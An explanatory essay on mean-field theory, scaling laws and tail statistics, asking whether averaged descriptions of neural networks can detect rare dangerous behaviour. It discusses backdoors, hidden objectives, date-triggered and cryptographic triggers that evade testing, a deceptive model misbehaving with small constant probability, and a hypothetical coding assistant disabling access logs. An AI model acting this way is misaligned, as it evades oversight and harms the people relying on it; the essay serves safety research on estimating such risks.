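# Rare dangerous behavior and the limits of averaged descriptions of neural networks

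## What averaged descriptions of neural networks are and what they predict

An averaged description of a neural network uses aggregate quantities, such as means, variances, spectra and loss curves, instead of individual weights and inputs. Physicists describe gases and solids in the same way. They can work out how a tyre will behave from its pressure, volume and temperature, without tracking its molecules. Since about 2018, mathematicians and physicists have developed comparable descriptions of neural networks, the systems behind modern AI, and some hope the resulting theory will one day support guarantees about safety.

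Some of the behaviors that most worry AI safety researchers are rare. A model may do well on nearly every input and badly on a few, so an average over inputs mostly reflects the ordinary ones. Whether a theory of averages is useful for understanding the exceptions depends on which quantity it averages and what it averages over.

### Networks, loss and the distribution of inputs

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers, such as an encoded image or text, into another. It consists of many simple units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results, and applies a fixed function, called the activation function, to the sum. The largest networks have hundreds of billions of adjustable parameters, most of them weights, and train on trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

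Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, reduce a deep learning system to four ingredients. There is an architecture, meaning the form of the function f(x; θ), where θ stands for all the parameters together. There is a dataset, a sample from some unknown distribution. There is a loss L(θ), which scores how badly the network does on the data, and there is a learning rule. In its basic form the rule is gradient descent:

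θ(next) = θ(now) − η ∇L(θ(now))

The gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each step moves the parameters a short distance in the opposite direction, and the learning rate η sets how far. Engineers can record every weight, gradient and loss value, so Simon and colleagues attribute the lack of a theory to the system's complexity rather than its opacity.

The loss is itself an average. For a network that predicts a number y, a common choice is the squared error

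L = E[(f(x) − y)²]

where E is the mean over the input distribution, that is, over the probabilities with which inputs occur. Every input counts in proportion to its probability. The training loss takes this mean over the examples that the network learns from, and the test loss takes it over fresh ones. If the inputs that arrive after release follow different probabilities, researchers speak of distribution shift, and a low test loss no longer carries over automatically.

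In discussions of rare misbehavior, a trigger is a feature of the input or situation that switches a behavior on. A backdoor is a trigger and response that someone has deliberately placed in a model that otherwise behaves normally. For example, a spam filter with a backdoor might work reliably but let through any message containing a certain nonsense phrase. A hidden objective is a goal that a model pursues but does not disclose and that ordinary tests do not show. In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, a talk on the mathematics of learning, Hoogland (2025) explained that ordinary tests can fail here because two models can behave identically on the training distribution and still behave differently after release. The classic worry is a model that acts like a well-behaved one throughout training and misbehaves later. No statistic of its training outputs can distinguish it from the well-behaved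 model, since both models' outputs are the same.

### Continuum descriptions in physics

A litre of air holds more than 10²² molecules. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume, temperature and amount of a gas without tracking individual molecules. Physicists derive the law in the limit of infinitely many particles, but it is accurate for real, finite amounts of gas. The continuum limit is the simpler description that appears as the number of parts grows without bound.

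Such limits depend on scale separation, the condition that fine details can vary without materially changing the coarse quantities of interest. In air at sea level, a molecule travels less than a tenth of a micrometre between collisions, while a ventilation duct is tens of centimetres across. An imaginary box ten micrometres wide is tiny beside the duct but still contains billions of molecules, so their average velocity is stable and can be used in the equations of fluid flow. About 120 kilometres up, molecules travel metres between collisions. A box much wider than that would not be small beside a spacecraft, so the fluid equations stop working.

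In solids, homogenization replaces a finely varied material with a uniform one that has the same large-scale response. For example, a wall might have many thin layers of equal thickness, with thermal conductivities that alternate between 1 and 3 units. Heat flows across the layers as if the wall were a uniform material with conductivity 1.5, the harmonic mean, and along them as if the conductivity were 2, the ordinary mean. Both averaged descriptions are correct, and which one to use depends on the observable, the measurable quantity that the description is meant to predict. Using 1.5 to predict heat flow along the layers would give a wrong answer.

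### The mean-field limit

The simplest network with a continuum limit has one hidden layer of n neurons:

f(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ aᵢ s(wᵢ·x)

Neuron i has a list of incoming weights wᵢ and a single outgoing weight aᵢ. The product wᵢ·x is the weighted sum of the inputs, and s is the activation function. The pair (aᵢ, wᵢ) fully describes the neuron.

Swapping two neurons leaves the sum as it was. So f depends only on which pairs occur and how often, and one can rewrite the sum, exactly and for any n, as an average over the distribution ρₙ that gives each neuron's pair a share of 1/n:

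f(x) = ∫ a s(w·x) dρₙ(a, w)

If the pairs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution ρ, then as n grows, f(x) converges by the law of large numbers to the same integral with ρ in place of ρₙ. Networks of ten thousand and ten million neurons therefore compute nearly the same function, which ρ describes without reference to individual weights. If a s(w·x) has a standard deviation of 1 across neurons, the typical gap between the network's output and its limit at a given x is 1/√n, or 0.01 for ten thousand neurons.

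That covers a network before training. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, showed that a similar reduction holds while the network learns. Write θᵢ for the parameters of neuron i and σ(x; θᵢ) for its contribution to the output. Multiplying out the squared error gives

L = constant + (2/n) Σᵢ V(θᵢ) + (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ U(θᵢ, θⱼ)

with V(θ) = −E[y σ(x; θ)] and U(θ, θ′) = E[σ(x; θ) σ(x; θ′)]. V is low for a neuron whose output tends to agree with the target, and U is high for two neurons that duplicate each other. Mei and colleagues compare the neurons to the particles of a gas. Each particle slides downhill on a landscape made of V plus the average of U over all the particles, and for large n it is enough to follow the density of the gas, which obeys a partial differential equation in which n does not appear. The approximation requires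 many more neurons than each neuron has parameters, and small training steps.

V and U are both means over the input distribution. The description therefore averages twice, over neurons and over inputs.

As a check, Mei and colleagues trained a network of 800 neurons to tell apart two clouds of points in 40 dimensions that had the same center but different spreads, 1.8 and 0.2. Because the task looks the same from every direction, the density reduces to a distribution over one number, the length of a neuron's weight vector. Histograms of that length at successive stages of training closely matched the curves from the equation, though Mei and colleagues call their examples unrealistic.

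If the outgoing weights stay bounded as n grows, the factor 1/n keeps each neuron's contribution to order 1/n, so deleting one neuron out of ten thousand shifts the output by roughly a ten-thousandth. Ten neurons could dominate the output on some input only if their outgoing weights were of order n, which the usual versions of the limit rule out.

Other choices of scale lead to other limits, so a neural network has no single continuum limit. With 1/√n in front of the sum, the weights hardly move during training, but their tiny changes add up to a large change in the output. This is called the lazy regime. With 1/n, the weights move further and the neurons come to respond to new features of the data. This is called the rich regime. Finite networks show the same contrast. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network of 200 neurons learned to imitate one with three. When they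 multiplied the output by 0.1, the weights grew and lined up with the three directions of the smaller network. When they multiplied it by 30, the loss still fell, but the weights barely moved. The choice of limit matters because lazy networks provably need enormous amounts of data to learn parities (whether the number of minus signs in a string is odd or even), which small networks can compute.

Real networks are finite and train for a long time, so the size of the averaged description's error matters. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden (2022), in *Trainability and Accuracy of Artificial Neural Networks*, derived fluctuations of order 1/√n around the limit during training, which under certain conditions shrink to order 1/n by the end. Their experiments, on a function from the physics of disordered magnets, agreed with the predicted scaling in up to 25 dimensions. Errors can also accumulate during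 training, and the standard bounds on them grow exponentially with training time. Glasgow and Bruna (2026), in *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks*, removed that growth for networks with one hidden layer, provided that the infinite network's loss falls roughly faster than 1/t², where t is the training time. Convergence under assumptions mild enough for more realistic problems is still largely an open question, according to *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026).

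Glasgow and Bruna bound the mean squared gap between the finite and the infinite network. The mean is again over the input distribution, so a small value still allows a large disagreement on a few improbable inputs. Such disagreement is not inevitable. Vaintrob and Hänni (2026), in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, studied networks of fixed depth whose inputs are strings of plus and minus ones. They proved that any infinite-width solution of low complexity has a counterpart of polynomial width that agrees with it, to within a small tolerance, on every input. The theorem is about an idealized Bayesian learner, which spreads probability over all settings of the weights and favors those that fit, so it does not cover gradient descent. In this setting, averaging over neurons loses nothing about rare inputs, but the match to the target function is still measured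 in mean square, which averages over inputs.

### What the averages predict well

The best-known regularity, found through experiments, is that within a family of architectures, the test loss falls as a power law in the amount of computation, the size of the dataset and the number of parameters. For N parameters, this means L ≈ C·N^(−α), a straight line on logarithmic axes. With α = 0.1, a value chosen for illustration, a network ten times larger has 0.79 times the loss, and one a hundred times larger has 0.63 times. A developer can fit the line on small models and predict the loss of a larger one before training it. Simon and colleagues concede, however, that no framework can yet reliably predict α from the data and the architecture. The law also predicts only loss, and Hoogland points out that forecasting any particular capability is much harder and noisier than forecasting the overall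 trend.

Infinite-width theory has been more directly useful for choosing learning rates. The best learning rate usually changes with a network's width, and searching for it on a large model takes a lot of compute. Greg Yang and coworkers, who extended the mean-field scaling to deep networks, worked out how initial weights and learning rates should change with width so that every layer keeps learning. They called this the maximal update parameterization, or µP. In a test on transformers, the architecture behind language models, the best learning rate under the standard setup fell as the models got wider. Under µP it stayed nearly constant, so a value tuned on a narrow model also worked for a wide one.

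Sharpness is the curvature of the loss in its most curved direction, and its value during training can be predicted numerically. When a network trains by gradient descent on its full dataset with learning rate η, the sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and then stays near that value. For a learning rate of 0.01, that is 200. Along a direction with curvature λ, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. If λ is below 200, any overshoots shrink with each step. At λ = 250 the factor is −1.5, so the overshoots grow, but higher-order terms in the loss push the network back toward flatter regions whenever the sharpness is above 200.

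Loss and sharpness both summarize a very large number of weights or examples. Simon and colleagues observe that the quantities in deep learning that follow laws most closely tend to be aggregates like these, though they add that even most aggregates follow no known simple law.

### Learning mechanics

In April 2026 Simon and 13 coauthors gathered such results into a program they named learning mechanics. They describe training as a kind of motion, in which parameters move under forces from the data. They look for coarse aggregate statistics of that motion and prefer accurate average-case predictions to rigorous worst-case bounds.

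The last preference matters most for safety. A worst-case bound holds for every case in some class, but it is usually loose. Classical learning theorists looked for such bounds until Zhang and colleagues showed in 2016 that ordinary networks can fit randomly assigned labels, where there is nothing to generalize. If a network can memorize noise, a guarantee based only on its limited capacity to fit data cannot explain why it does well on real data. The title of a 2026 blog post on this result, *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, gives an idea of the mood afterwards. An average-case prediction avoids the problem by giving the typical value for typical data, which an experiment can test, but it guarantees nothing about exceptional cases.

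Much of the program relies on what Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis, the belief that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones, much as a weather model on a grid approximates a continuous atmosphere. They acknowledge that nobody has proved the hypothesis or made it precise. It would be false if finite size brought some general benefit that nothing else could provide.

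Their seven requirements for the theory include a stated regime of validity, meaning the conditions under which it holds. Every branch of physics has such limits. Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics to fail in many "small-scale, handcrafted, or otherwise special cases" and accept this in exchange for a simple picture elsewhere. They probably had toy networks in mind. But a backdoor is handcrafted too, and the passage leaves unclear whether the theory would apply to a large, otherwise ordinary network that contains one.

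Another requirement is usefulness, and here the program names "rigorous foundations for AI safety work" as a goal. Part of the reasoning is that governments can hardly regulate a technology that nobody can clearly describe. The more specific hope concerns mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the internal mechanisms of trained networks. Its practitioners work with assumptions that a mathematical theory could make precise or refute, for instance that each feature inside a network is active on only a small fraction of inputs. (Other researchers want to borrow renormalization, the physicists' technique for moving between scales, for similar purposes.)

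Hoogland uses the history of steam to argue for theory. In 1817 a boiler explosion on a steam packet at Norwich killed ten people, and a parliamentary committee recommended wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests. Thermodynamics and the kinetic theory of gases came decades later and explained what the engineers had been doing. Hoogland compares today's safety evaluations to the pressure tests and scaling laws to the early gas laws, with the deeper theory still to come. The parallel is encouraging about theory in general, but it does not settle whether the eventual theory will cover the failures people fear.

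### Skeptics and replies

Simon and colleagues anticipated the objection that decades of work have produced no theory. They reply that the practical success of deep learning is recent and that the field now has far more people and far better experiments. They also argue that language models are not too complicated for theory, because local theories of single components, such as µP, already help with large models. They think a theory of data, which some critics want instead, is also necessary. Other critics expect AI systems to work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues doubt that AI will manage this in isolation, and they argue that human oversight of AI will need a theory that humans can follow.

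The objection most relevant to safety is that a model's high-level behavior is what matters, and a low-level theory cannot explain it. Simon and colleagues respond by proposing a division of labor in which learning mechanics is the physics of deep learning, interpretability is its biology, and the study of capabilities, personality and goals is its psychology.

LawrenceC, who writes on the forum LessWrong, was unconvinced. In *Quick Paper Review*, posted the same month, LawrenceC found the paper's case that some theory will exist stronger than its case that the theory will be broad or useful, but gave all three claims at most a "maybe". LawrenceC argued that the field has mostly explained facts experimenters already knew, and that even µP could have come from trial and error or a simple toy model. The sharper complaint was that learning mechanics is "far less ambitious" than even moderate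 versions of rigorous interpretability, because it offers no hope of understanding the algorithm inside any particular network, let alone of serving as a tool for audits. A commenter added that behaving like a gas is a generic property, whereas fracture strength can depend on the sample.

Days later, LawrenceC partly retracted this criticism in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. After reading more of the mean-field literature and the work that led to µP, LawrenceC thought this line of research had made cumulative progress and produced predictions that experiments confirmed, and planned to recommend it to mathematically minded newcomers. In the comments, though, LawrenceC agreed with a reader that µP by itself has almost no relevance to safety.

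The second post does not address the point about audits. An auditor wants to know whether one particular network contains, say, a backdoor, whereas learning mechanics describes what networks with a given architecture, dataset and learning rule typically become. Simon and colleagues set a similar limit, since they treat a model's goals as part of its psychology, the level they consider farthest from their own, and count on interpretability to connect the two levels.

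## The argument and the different meanings of a rare behavior

In an online discussion of AI safety, one participant objected to the claim that humans cannot secure a matrix of 175 billion numbers, meaning the weights of a large language model. The participant suggested that the same reasoning would imply that humans could not secure an engine containing 10²³ gas molecules. Yet engineers build safe engines, because large collections of parts often obey laws much simpler than a list of the parts. Another participant replied that a single weight, or a small fraction of the weights, can have a disproportionately large effect, whereas a single gas molecule cannot.

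### The dispute over the gas comparison

Safety might still be hard or even impossible, but the defender of the comparison claimed only that a large number of weights does not prove it. The objects worth studying probably involve many weights at once, as pressure involves many molecules. Simon and colleagues similarly argue that a theory has to leave detail out, as a map must, because one at the full resolution of the world would be as big as the world and of little use. The defender also doubted that trained networks depend delicately on individual weights, since gradient descent works badly when some parameters are extremely sensitive.

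Sharpness tends to stay near 2/η, which gives this some support because it limits how sensitive the loss can be to any one weight. But an input with a probability of one in a billion contributes only a billionth of its own curvature to the curvature of the loss. A weight could therefore have almost no effect on the loss and still determine what the network does on that input. The critic claimed only that small changes in the weights can greatly alter behavior under some conditions, so both participants may be right.

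Another difference between engines and language models is that anyone can type an improbable sentence into a chatbot, but nobody can deliberately put a gas into one of its improbable, dangerous arrangements. For example, all the molecules in a cylinder could in principle gather in one half of it, but with 10²³ molecules the probability is one in 2 to the power 10²³. Other participants added that industrial chemists control their conditions tightly because they want one consistent product, whereas people want AI systems to cope with all sorts of situations.

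Defenders of the original claim also argued that engineers usually make a complex artifact secure by restricting how they build it. Programmers can leave backdoors out of a program they write, but they have great difficulty showing that an unfamiliar program from the internet contains none. A network produced by gradient descent is more like the unfamiliar program. This argument does not depend on the number of weights, so the gas comparison does not refute it.

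### The argument in five steps

The critic's reply can be expanded into an argument about guarantees:

1. An averaged description counts each input in proportion to its probability and each parameter in proportion to its share of the whole.
2. Some dangerous behaviors occur only on inputs of tiny probability.
3. A small number of parameters can carry such a behavior.
4. Two networks can therefore share an averaged description, to within any realistic error, although one is dangerous and the other is not.
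5. A guarantee that rests on the description alone therefore does not cover the danger.

The first premise is true of means, but not every aggregate is a mean. For example, a single extreme direction can determine the sharpness. Theorists can also choose what to average. The probability of a catastrophe is the mean of a quantity that equals 1 when the catastrophe happens and 0 when it does not, and theorists don't have to compute it over ordinary inputs.

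That freedom also raises a problem for the second premise. Whether a probability is tiny depends on the distribution, and an input that is rare in a general benchmark may be common in a test designed to provoke misbehavior. The nonprofit Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* adds that a model that only pretends to be benign will probably misjudge its situation occasionally and so misbehave during tests too, though perhaps too rarely for testers to notice.

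One objection to the third premise is that catastrophic actions are complex. The Alignment Research Center thinks AI systems could not take them at random. Planning one would presumably draw on abilities spread over much of the network, so a few weights might trigger the behavior without encoding it. The usual mean-field limits also prevent ten neurons out of ten thousand from dominating the output. However, the argument may not require the behavior to depend on few parameters. In the lazy regime, a behavior could be spread too thinly over the weights for an average to show it.

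Whether step 4 follows depends on how much information about the network the description retains. The loss is a single number shared by a great many networks. The mean-field density ρ retains far more, since it determines the infinite network's output on every input, including triggers, so two infinite networks with the same ρ are equally dangerous. For finite networks, step 4 depends on how closely they match the infinite network on the trigger inputs.

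Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, offer a way to resist the conclusion. They want tools that discard fine detail and bound the influence of whatever they discard. If that bound were small enough and held on every relevant input, a coarse description could still rule out the dangerous behavior. Their paper is a research agenda, and where guarantees can't be achieved, they would accept diagnostics that show when the detail is safe to ignore.

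### Four meanings of "rare"

For a deterministic model, rarity is a matter of inputs. Let M(x) be the model's output on input x, let C be a detector that returns 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, and let D be the input distribution. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study the probability

p = P(C(M(x)) = 1), with x drawn from D

when p is too small to estimate by random sampling. The Alignment Research Center reserves "catastrophic" for behavior that must never occur in the real world. Destroying all life on Earth would qualify, but a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian would not. D need not be ordinary traffic either. A red team, a group that tries to provoke failures, is also a process that produces inputs, and one can ask how likely it is to hit on a catastrophic one even if it never has.

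Most language models in use are not deterministic. They write one token at a time and draw each from a probability distribution, so the same question can get different answers. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, therefore hold the input fixed and study

q(x) = P(Φ(y) = 1), with y drawn from the model's possible outputs on x

where Φ equals 1 for outputs that count as failures. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, treat inputs and outputs as two axes of safety and criticize tests that draw only one or a few outputs per input. When they put harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the share that got a harmful answer rose from 1.6% with one answer each to 74% with 10,000.

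The overall failure rate is the mean of q(x) over the inputs, and very different models can share it. A model that always fails on one input in a million has a rate of 10⁻⁶, and so does a model that fails once in a million samples on every input. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the work of the Alignment Research Center, remarked that one can treat a random model as a deterministic one by adding some random bits to its input. The two cases are therefore formally the same, but the difference matters to a developer. If users start to send the inputs on which the first model fails, its failure rate can climb to 1, while the second model's rate stays at 10⁻⁶ whatever they send.

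The second model can still do harm. At a million queries a day, it fails once a day on average, with a 63% chance of at least one failure on any given day. A deceptive model could even behave this way deliberately. The Alignment Research Center points out that an AI system usually spends far more time in use than in training, so it could misbehave with a small constant probability, without a trigger. At 10⁻⁸ per task, it would have about a 90% chance of completing ten million training tasks without incident, but would average about a hundred incidents over ten billion tasks in use.

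A behavior is rare across training runs if few runs produce a network that has it. Repeating a run with different random initial weights produces a different network. If one run in a thousand produced a network with a hidden objective, that objective might still influence everything that network did. The mean-field equation describes the typical run, so it would not reveal the objective. The odds would not improve after release, because every user of that model would get the same weights. Knowing the odds for random networks would not be enough to determine the risk from a trained one. The Alignment Research Center warns that treating a trained network as a random one would give a terrible estimate, since training has selected it.

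Rarity across parameters is a count of the weights that control a behavior, not the probability that the behavior occurs. If 1,000 weights out of 100 billion control a behavior, they make up a hundred-millionth of the network, whether the behavior appears once a year or in every sentence. Conversely, the response to a very unusual input may involve most of the network. Evidence that dangerous behaviors occur on few inputs is therefore no evidence that few parameters control them.

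### Rare, conditional and worst-case

A behavior is conditional if its probability depends strongly on some feature of the situation. The feature can be common. A model that gives worse legal advice in French than in English misbehaves conditionally, but it may do so often if most of its users write in French. A model that fails once in a million samples on every input misbehaves rarely but not conditionally.

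An average-case statement about failures describes the mean of q(x), while a worst-case statement describes its maximum, however improbable the input that produces it. The mean can be one in a billion even when the maximum is 1.

Hilton says that the interest in tiny probabilities is really an interest in worst-case behavior, because distribution shift can make those probabilities much larger. If no input becomes more than K times as likely after release as it was in testing, the failure rate can rise at most K-fold. For example, if K is a million, a failure rate of 10⁻¹² in testing can rise to at most 10⁻⁶. But if a dangerous input had no chance of appearing in testing and users do send it, no finite K exists and the bound does not apply.

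Such shifts can be deliberate or accidental. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) mentions jailbreaks, prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards, and goal misgeneralization, in which a model carries an unintended goal into new situations. Attackers may also search harder than the red team did.

### Three cases

Hilton's main example is a model that checks, on every input, whether the year is 2032, perhaps from the dates on newspaper articles. It behaves exactly as its developers want unless it finds that the year is 2032, in which case it does something completely different. The probability of misbehavior is near zero in testing and near one in 2032, although the weights are the same.

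Testers could alter the dates on old articles, but a capable model might notice that the rest of the text did not fit and infer that it was being tested. Cryptographic triggers would be even harder to test for. A hash function is easy to compute and very hard to run backwards, so if a model misbehaved only on inputs that hash to a long string of zeros, testers might never find such an input. Hilton suggests randomizing the details that testers cannot predict, such as the name of the president, in the hope that some of the resulting documents are convincing. The testers would then estimate the probability of misbehavior over the whole collection without having to find a document that causes it.

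An audience member asked why a probability under an ordinary distribution of inputs should tell us about more adversarial ones. Hilton replied that adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs that make it fail, also requires someone to invent plausible situations, but he was not sure this was a good answer. The Alignment Research Center concedes that the approach would miss a model that misbehaves only on a particular input that the testers do not know about or cannot produce.

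The 2032 model's misbehavior is conditional and, during testing, rare across inputs. A convincing document from 2032 would set it off nearly every time, so it is not rare across samples. If the date check sits in a small part of the network, the misbehavior is also rare across parameters. Hilton hopes researchers who look inside the model could then find that part and disable it.

A dangerous answer can be rare even when the request is common. Suppose a model refuses a certain request for help with a chemical weapon in all but one of ten million answers. The request itself may be fairly common, so the premise about improbable inputs does not apply. A tester who draws 10,000 answers has a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, but if users make the request a billion times, about a hundred of them will get help. A worst-case standard for outputs doesn't help here, because an ordinary language model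 gives every possible text some probability unless its developers cut off the unlikely tokens. For Yang and colleagues, safe deployment therefore depends on how often such events occur, not on whether they can. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewrites of a query could shift the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so a one-in-ten-million failure might become a one-in-ten-thousand failure when someone phrases the request differently.

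The third case is a behavior that is common within one unusual kind of task. Suppose a coding assistant switches off the access logs in 30% of the jobs where it moves old hospital records to a new database. If such jobs make up one request in 100,000, the overall failure rate is three in a million, and a general test of 10,000 requests has a 97% chance of finding no failures. A contractor who does only this work would run into the problem within days. A tester who thought to try such jobs would have a 97% chance of catching at least one failure in ten attempts.

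## How little a rare behavior changes an average

Suppose two models give the same output on every input outside a set S, which has total probability p. Let h be any quantity that depends on the input and the model's output, such as a loss or a harm score, and suppose that h always lies between −B and B. Outside S, h takes the same value for both models. Inside S, the two values differ by at most 2B. With h₁ and h₂ for the values under the two models, it follows that

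|E[h₁] − E[h₂]| ≤ 2Bp

The bound concerns only the models' outputs, so it holds regardless of their size, architecture or training, even if their weights differ completely.

A language model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that token. Guessing uniformly among 22,000 tokens gives a loss of about 10, so B = 10 is a reasonable cap on the loss. Because a loss is never negative, if the models differ on one input in a million, their average losses differ by at most 0.00001.

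Retraining the same model changes the loss much more. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of about 0.008 among five runs of a 300-million-parameter language model that differed only in initial random weights and data order. *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) found 0.002 to 0.006 for translation models, and *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found gaps well above 0.002 between repeated runs. A shift of 0.00002 is 400 times smaller than a standard deviation of 0.008, which is too small to notice. Even a behavior that occurs on one input in 2,500 could change the loss by at most one standard deviation.

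These figures may overstate the real variation. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) found that, across repeated training runs, a random seed that does unusually well on one test set does no better than average on another. Performance over the whole distribution varies little from run to run, and much of the spread in test scores comes from the finite size of the test set. But measuring the average over the whole distribution precisely takes a very large sample. If the loss has a standard deviation of 1 across examples, a tester needs 2.5 billion examples to bring the standard error down to 0.00002.

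Running both models on the same inputs takes far fewer samples, because the ordinary variation cancels. The difference between them is exactly zero until an input from S appears, which should take about a million tries. However, this method requires a copy of the suspect model that lacks the rare behavior but is otherwise identical, which an auditor seldom has.

The bound also depends on the cap on h. In principle the logarithmic loss has no upper limit, but to raise the average by 0.008 it would have to average 8,000 on the inputs in S. Rare cases can, however, account for nearly all of the mean damage in dollars. If one query in a million causes $10 billion in damage, those queries add $10,000 per query to the mean.

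The same arithmetic applies to training, because the gradient of the loss is a mean over inputs and the inputs in S contribute to it in proportion to p. This is one way to understand the Alignment Research Center's warning that training for average performance can fail to control the probability of rare, harmful events.

### A Gaussian with one extra point

An averaged description can include more than the mean. The k-th moment of a random quantity X is the average of Xᵏ, and higher moments give more weight to extreme values. Suppose X is a score inside a model that sets off a harmful action when it reaches 8. It normally follows a standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, but with probability 10⁻⁶ it equals exactly 8. The even moments then have two parts:

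| Moment | From the Gaussian | From the point at 8 | Second part relative to first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 1 | 0.000064 | 0.006% |
| 4th | 3 | 0.0041 | 0.14% |
| 6th | 15 | 0.26 | 1.7% |
| 8th | 105 | 16.8 | 16% |
| 10th | 945 | 1,074 | 114% |
| 12th | 10,395 | 68,719 | 661% |

The variance rises by about 6 parts in 100,000 and the fourth moment by 0.14%, but the chance of reaching 8 rises more than a billionfold, from about 6×10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻⁶. Fitting a new Gaussian to the altered mean and variance would raise the estimated chance by only about 0.2%. The extra point dominates the even moments only from the tenth on.

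The odd moments of a standard Gaussian are zero, so the whole third moment, about 0.0005, comes from the extra point at 8. Distinguishing that value from sampling noise would take roughly 57 million draws. The number 8 would appear about 57 times in that many draws, so the third moment would not be needed to detect it.

High moments help only if someone can calculate them from the network itself instead of estimating them from samples. A sample of 100,000 draws has a 90% chance of containing no 8, and its tenth moment is then that of a Gaussian sample. Cumulants also summarize a distribution's shape, beginning with the mean and the variance. They carry the same information as the moments, so a theory that keeps only the first few cumulants has the same weakness as one that keeps only the first few moments.

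### Ordinary fluctuations and large deviations

Much of the theory of wide networks relies on the central limit theorem. When a sum has many independent terms with finite variance, its fluctuations are approximately Gaussian, whatever the distribution of the individual terms. For a sum of n terms, the approximation is good for deviations of order √n. Touchette (2008) writes in *The large deviation approach to statistical mechanics* that it gives no useful information about larger deviations.

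The theory of large deviations, which the mathematician Harald Cramér began in the 1930s, covers the region beyond. For many kinds of terms, the probability that their mean comes out near s is roughly

P(mean ≈ s) ≈ e^(−nJ(s))

where J, the rate function, is zero at the expected value and positive elsewhere. Cramér's formula for independent terms is J(s) = max over k of [ks − ln E(e^(kX))]. Near the expected value J is a parabola, and its curvature depends only on the variance. That is the region of the central limit theorem. Further away, J depends on the whole distribution of the terms.

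Touchette works out the rate function for terms with an exponential distribution, such as waiting times. If the expected wait is one minute, the rate function is J(s) = s − 1 − ln s, where s is the observed average wait in minutes. The total of 100 waits has an expected value of 100 minutes and a standard deviation of 10. The chance that it exceeds 110 minutes is about 16%, and the Gaussian approximation gives nearly the same number. The chance that it exceeds 200 minutes is about 2×10⁻¹⁵, more than 200 million times higher than the Gaussian approximation of 8×10⁻²⁴. The large-deviation estimate, e^(−30.7) or about 5×10⁻¹⁴, is about 25 times too high, a much smaller error.

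This works because exponential waiting times have light tails, meaning that E(e^(kX)) is finite for small positive k. An extreme sum of light-tailed terms comes from many terms that are all somewhat larger than usual. With heavy tails the average is infinite for every positive k, and Cramér's method breaks down. For a broad class of heavy-tailed distributions, Cristadoro and Pozzoli (2024), in *Precise large deviations through a uniform Tauberian theorem*, give the replacement, the big-jump principle:

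P(sum > x) ≈ n·P(X > x) ≈ P(largest term > x)

for very large x. One term is responsible for nearly the whole excess. *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* (2023) illustrates the contrast with just two terms. If their sum is very large, light-tailed terms contribute about half each, whereas with heavy tails one of them supplies almost everything.

Suppose each of 100 insurance claims is at least 1 unit and exceeds x units with probability 1/x³. The expected total is 150 and the standard deviation is about 8.7. The variance is finite, so the central limit theorem holds, and its normal approximation gives a probability of about 4×10⁻³¹ that the total exceeds 250. The actual probability is about one in 10,000, and nearly all of it comes from cases where a single claim is around 100. The exponential form of large-deviation theory doesn't help either, because the probability falls too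 slowly for tails like these and the rate function is zero.

In a neural network, the terms in the average are the contributions of individual neurons. If those contributions had heavy tails, one neuron could produce an extreme output alone, but the usual mean-field limits rule that out. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden derived ordinary fluctuations of order 1/√n, and using their Gaussian shape to estimate the probability of a ten-standard-deviation event would repeat the mistake with the waiting times. Trained neurons are also not independent, since each adjusts to the others. Large-deviation theory has versions for dependent terms, but someone would have to work out the rate function for the network in question.

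### What clean tests prove

If a behavior occurs with probability p on an input drawn from the input distribution, the probability that n independent draws all fail to trigger it is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). This falls to 5% when np is about 3. A tester therefore needs about 3/p samples for a 95% chance of seeing the behavior at least once, which is three million samples for p = 10⁻⁶.

After n tests with no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Drug regulators apply the same rule to side effects that never appeared in clinical trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If 3,000 patients took a drug and none had liver failure, the trial supports only the claim that fewer than one patient in 1,000 will. The true rate can be far below this limit, so the rule sometimes makes an unobserved side effect look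 more common than it is.

If a service answers a billion queries a day, a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ means an average of 1,000 failures a day, and three million clean tests would not rule that out. Lowering the upper limit to an average of one failure a day takes three billion clean tests, equal to three days of traffic. It is much harder to exclude a catastrophe that must never happen. The service would answer 3.65 trillion queries in ten years, so keeping the total chance of a catastrophe below 1% over that period would require a probability below about 3×10⁻¹⁵ per query. Demonstrating that by testing would take about 10¹⁵ clean trials, or 3,000 years of traffic.

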